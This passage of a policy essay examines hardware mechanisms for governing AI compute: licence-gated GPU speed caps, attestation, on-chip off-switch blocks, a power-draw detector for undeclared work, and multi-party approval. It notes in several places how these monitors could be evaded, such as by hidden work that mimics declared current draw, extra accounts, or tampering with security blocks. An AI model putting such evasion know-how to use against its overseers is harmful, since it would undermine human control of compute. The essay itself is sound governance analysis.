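The choice of meter also matters, and the options O'Gara and colleagues list include clock time, energy, arithmetic and memory traffic. An allowance of arithmetic operations would be a poor limit on inference. In the earlier example, an A100 decoding for one user did about 2 trillion operations per second, out of a possible 312 trillion, so an allowance meant to last one day at full speed would last about 150 days. Clock cycles are a better measure, because they pass at much the same rate whether the chip is calculating or waiting for memory.

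How much a missing licence delays the user depends on how low the cap is. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND, a research organisation, in which a GPU falls to 1 percent of its performance when the licence expires. A two-hour program would then take more than eight days, compared with four hours under a cap at half speed.

### Which parts exist in 2026?

| Part of the design | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
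| Signed report on a GPU's hardware, firmware and driver | Available on Nvidia's data-centre chips |
| Signed report on the program loaded | Available, but the computer's CPU has to supply it |
| Tamper-resistant meter | Not available; chips have counters, but for debugging |
| Licence that lifts a speed cap | Not available on AI chips; Intel sells licences that unlock features of its chips |
| Approval by several parties together | No prototype |

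Attestation is the most advanced part. According to NVIDIA's documentation, a GPU's report covers its hardware configuration, firmware, driver microcode and operating state. The documentation does not list the user's program. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how a verifier compares the measurements in the report with a list of allowed values.

The program's hash has to come from the CPU. *C8s* (2026) is a system for running software on protected computers. Its signed report covers everything from the firmware to the program the user deployed, and includes the GPU's evidence. Intel's documentation describes two independent verifiers, one for the CPU's protected environment and one for the Nvidia GPU. Nvidia has extended this protection to a full rack of 72 GPUs on its newest system, Vera Rubin.

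*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that inference lost about 1 to 3 percent of its speed in this protected mode, or 30 to 40 percent when the software was badly configured. Training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13 percent because the hardware had to encrypt the traffic between them. Protected mode also switches off the tools that record each small program a GPU runs, because they could leak data. A detector like Wave depends on those records, so it probably would not work in this mode.

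Licensing is further away. Ansari rates a version built on today's attestation as near-term, but says one that could withstand a government with physical access to the chips still needs research. Petrie and Aarne (2025) say in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the quickest route would be new firmware for existing chips. This would probably need the chip designer's help, since the chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates such firmware as very unlikely to be secure against states, and suggests adding security cameras to reveal tampering. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if manufacturers instead built the mechanism into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI.

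*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed hardware design. The design places thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling an essential operation such as addition. A block generates a random number, and the authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block then adds to its allowance of operations, which falls each time it performs one. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. On an H100, 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of the chip.

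Petrie's blocks stop working when the allowance runs out, so a speed cap would need a version that left part of the chip running. The authority would also need to automate its signing. In Petrie's example, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences a day for each block, would require about 23,000 signatures per second.

### Checking a match with the declaration

An authority that doesn't fully trust these reports could look for independent evidence. Kimpson's declared-work detector, for example, caught every episode of hidden training in its continuous test. Its probe measured the GPU's current about 200,000 times a second, and software summarised each five seconds of readings with 25 features describing the signal's shape rather than its strength.

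The detector was an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that randomly split the recordings of declared decode, prefill and idling. A recording unlike the rest is separated from them after only a few splits, so it gets a high score. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5 percent of a separate set of declared recordings exceeded it. On the test day, the detector flagged 0.6 percent of decode recordings and 0.1 percent of idle ones.

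Checking whether a chip is running declared work is easier than recognising all restricted work. A general detector has to separate permitted programs from restricted ones, including programs that nobody has written yet. With a declaration, the detector only has to recognise a short list of permitted programs, and anything else counts as undeclared. The inspector can build it by recording the permitted work on the monitored chip, without any examples of prohibited work. An evader has to imitate a specific program, whereas evading a training detector only requires making training look like something else.

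Kimpson's comparison with ordinary classifiers partly supports this. A classifier that followed Gargiulo and Kulp's design and learned from separate recordings caught only 0.6 percent of the best-hidden training, while the declared-work detector caught all of it. Classifiers that learned from both the declared work and examples of training also caught all of it, so much of the detector's advantage seems to come from having recordings of the declared work.

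The method can miss hidden work whose current draw resembles that of the declared work, or any hidden work if the reference recordings are incomplete or corrupted. The margin in the experiment was thin. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training hidden alongside inference, undisguised training and non-AI programs scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The scores did not distinguish between these three kinds of undeclared work, so an alarm meant only that the GPU was doing something undeclared, which is enough for a default cap.

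The probe's readings could help decide whether to issue the next licence. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing licences only after auditors receive evidence that the chips followed the rules. With one-day licences, a chip would keep running fast for half a day on average after an alarm, even if the alarm came within seconds.

### A weather centre with fixed code

A weather centre is close to the ideal user because it may run the same forecasting program several times a day for months, so one review covers hundreds of runs. The observations change every day, but the hash stays the same if it covers only the program. Petrie and colleagues mention that an authority could sign commonly run simulations as safe in advance.

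The approach also works for neural weather forecasts. A chip can hardly distinguish Pangu-Weather from a language model, but an authority can examine the program and its weights once and decide, based on what the program is for, whether to approve that exact combination. The same goes for the protein model ProtGPT2.

The centre would still lose some speed. Large simulations exchange data between chips constantly, so their loss in protected mode may be closer to the 10 to 13 percent for training than to the 1 to 3 percent for inference. A two-hour forecast would then take about a quarter of an hour longer. This is only a guess, because the benchmark covered neither simulations nor traffic between separate machines.

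### A university with hundreds of changing programs

At a university, a researcher may fix a bug, run the program and change it again within the hour, and each version has a new hash. Suppose 300 researchers each produce five versions a day, and a reviewer needs 15 minutes per version. The reviews would take 375 hours a day, the work of about 47 full-time staff.

The authority could instead approve a general environment, such as a programming language with its scientific libraries. Researchers could then change their code freely, but the same environment could run a language model, so the approval would be weak evidence of what the chip was doing.

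A better compromise might be to let users write and test programs at the capped speed and seek approval only for long runs. This works if the cap is mild. A two-minute test takes four minutes at half speed, but more than three hours at 1 percent of full speed. Petrie and colleagues also suggest always allowing clusters too small to be dangerous, provided their outside connections are too slow for anyone to combine them into a larger one. That would exempt many university machines from the cap, but those machines could then run small language models at full speed.

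Monitoring the power supply would also be harder. Kimpson's shortest recordings of declared work lasted about 14 minutes. At that length, recording 300 programs would take about 70 hours on each monitored chip, and longer if the code changed or the recordings were repeated on other days. A longer list of permitted programs would also give hidden work more patterns to resemble. Kimpson did not test how well the method works as the list grows.

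### A company serving a general-purpose model

A company's paperwork could be simple, because thousands of chips may run the same model and serving software. The authority could approve both by their hashes, and attestation could show that the company had loaded the approved versions.

But this approval doesn't establish whether customers run agents on the model, and the chip can rarely detect whether they do. The software that turns the model's answers into actions may run on the customer's own computer, which the authority has not examined. Ansari points out that an agent's capability comes from this surrounding software as much as from the model, and that the developer, the company running the model and the user may be three different parties. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that flexHEGs have limited information about where their inputs come from and how their outputs are used.

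If the rule restricts all language-model inference, the authority can refuse to approve the model. The company's chips then stay capped, while the weather centre's run at full speed. If the rule restricts only agents, the authority could approve only serving software that limits how fast each customer's requests run. Attestation would show that the company had loaded this software, but the software, not the chip, would enforce the speed limit. Customers could also open several accounts, and those running chatbots would face the same limit as those running agents.

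### Delay and privacy

Users have to wait for licences, and they have to renew shorter ones more often. Petrie and Aarne reply that the checks should be automatic and the burden small. They would accept a cost increase of roughly 1 to 2 percent in typical cases, 5 percent if regulation required it, and 20 percent with high-level support. Automation is a good answer for programs the authority already knows, but a person may still need to examine a new one.

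Users may also object to telling an authority what they run, because companies worry about trade secrets and governments about military ones. O'Gara and colleagues cite the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency designed to give government agencies access to voice messages. It met heavy criticism, and few manufacturers or users adopted it. Even for ordinary attestation, NVIDIA's service collects the GPU's unique identity and the user's IP address, though the company promises to delete them when it no longer needs them.

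Supporters of flexHEGs reply that the device can check the details itself and report only a conclusion, for example that a group of chips did no AI work in a given month. Reporting only the conclusion protects the data and the details of each run. Petrie and colleagues would also make the design open source so that outsiders could look for hidden surveillance. But a hash doesn't show an authority what a program does, so someone the authority trusts must first examine the program. If the code is secret, that review would have to be confidential.

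### Who approves, and what if nobody answers?

Whoever signs the licences can slow every chip that depends on them. Ansari considers this more a political problem than a technical one, because many states would not accept a foreign authority with that power. The usual proposal, as with Aguirre's licences, is to require several signatures. Petrie and colleagues add a "bill of rights", a set of computations that a chip would always run, even without a licence. No one has built a system of joint approval for AI chips, and Ansari lists as an open question what should happen when one signatory doesn't respond.

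The number of signatures required greatly affects how often approval fails. Suppose five governments share the power to approve, and each is unavailable on one day in 100, independently of the others. If all five must sign, approval fails on about 5 percent of days. If any three are enough, it fails on about one day in 100,000. Requiring all five also gives each government a veto, so one hostile government could slow everyone's chips.

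A broken network connection could have the same effect. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as backups. Keeping copies of the signing keys in several places would guard against their loss. These measures would cover most outages, but in Petrie's main design the allowance resets to zero when a chip loses power. If a storm cut both the electricity and the network, a weather centre would restart with no allowance, even if its last licence had not expired.

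If the cap were mild, a chip that slowed down instead of stopping would at least produce the forecast late. Permanent approval under the bill of rights would avoid the delay by letting the centre's program run at full speed without contacting anyone. But Petrie and colleagues warn that nobody could reliably correct a mistake in these permanent rules, and that a model's dangers may become clear only long after its release. The risk of permanently approving something dangerous is small for a weather simulation and much larger for a general-purpose language model.
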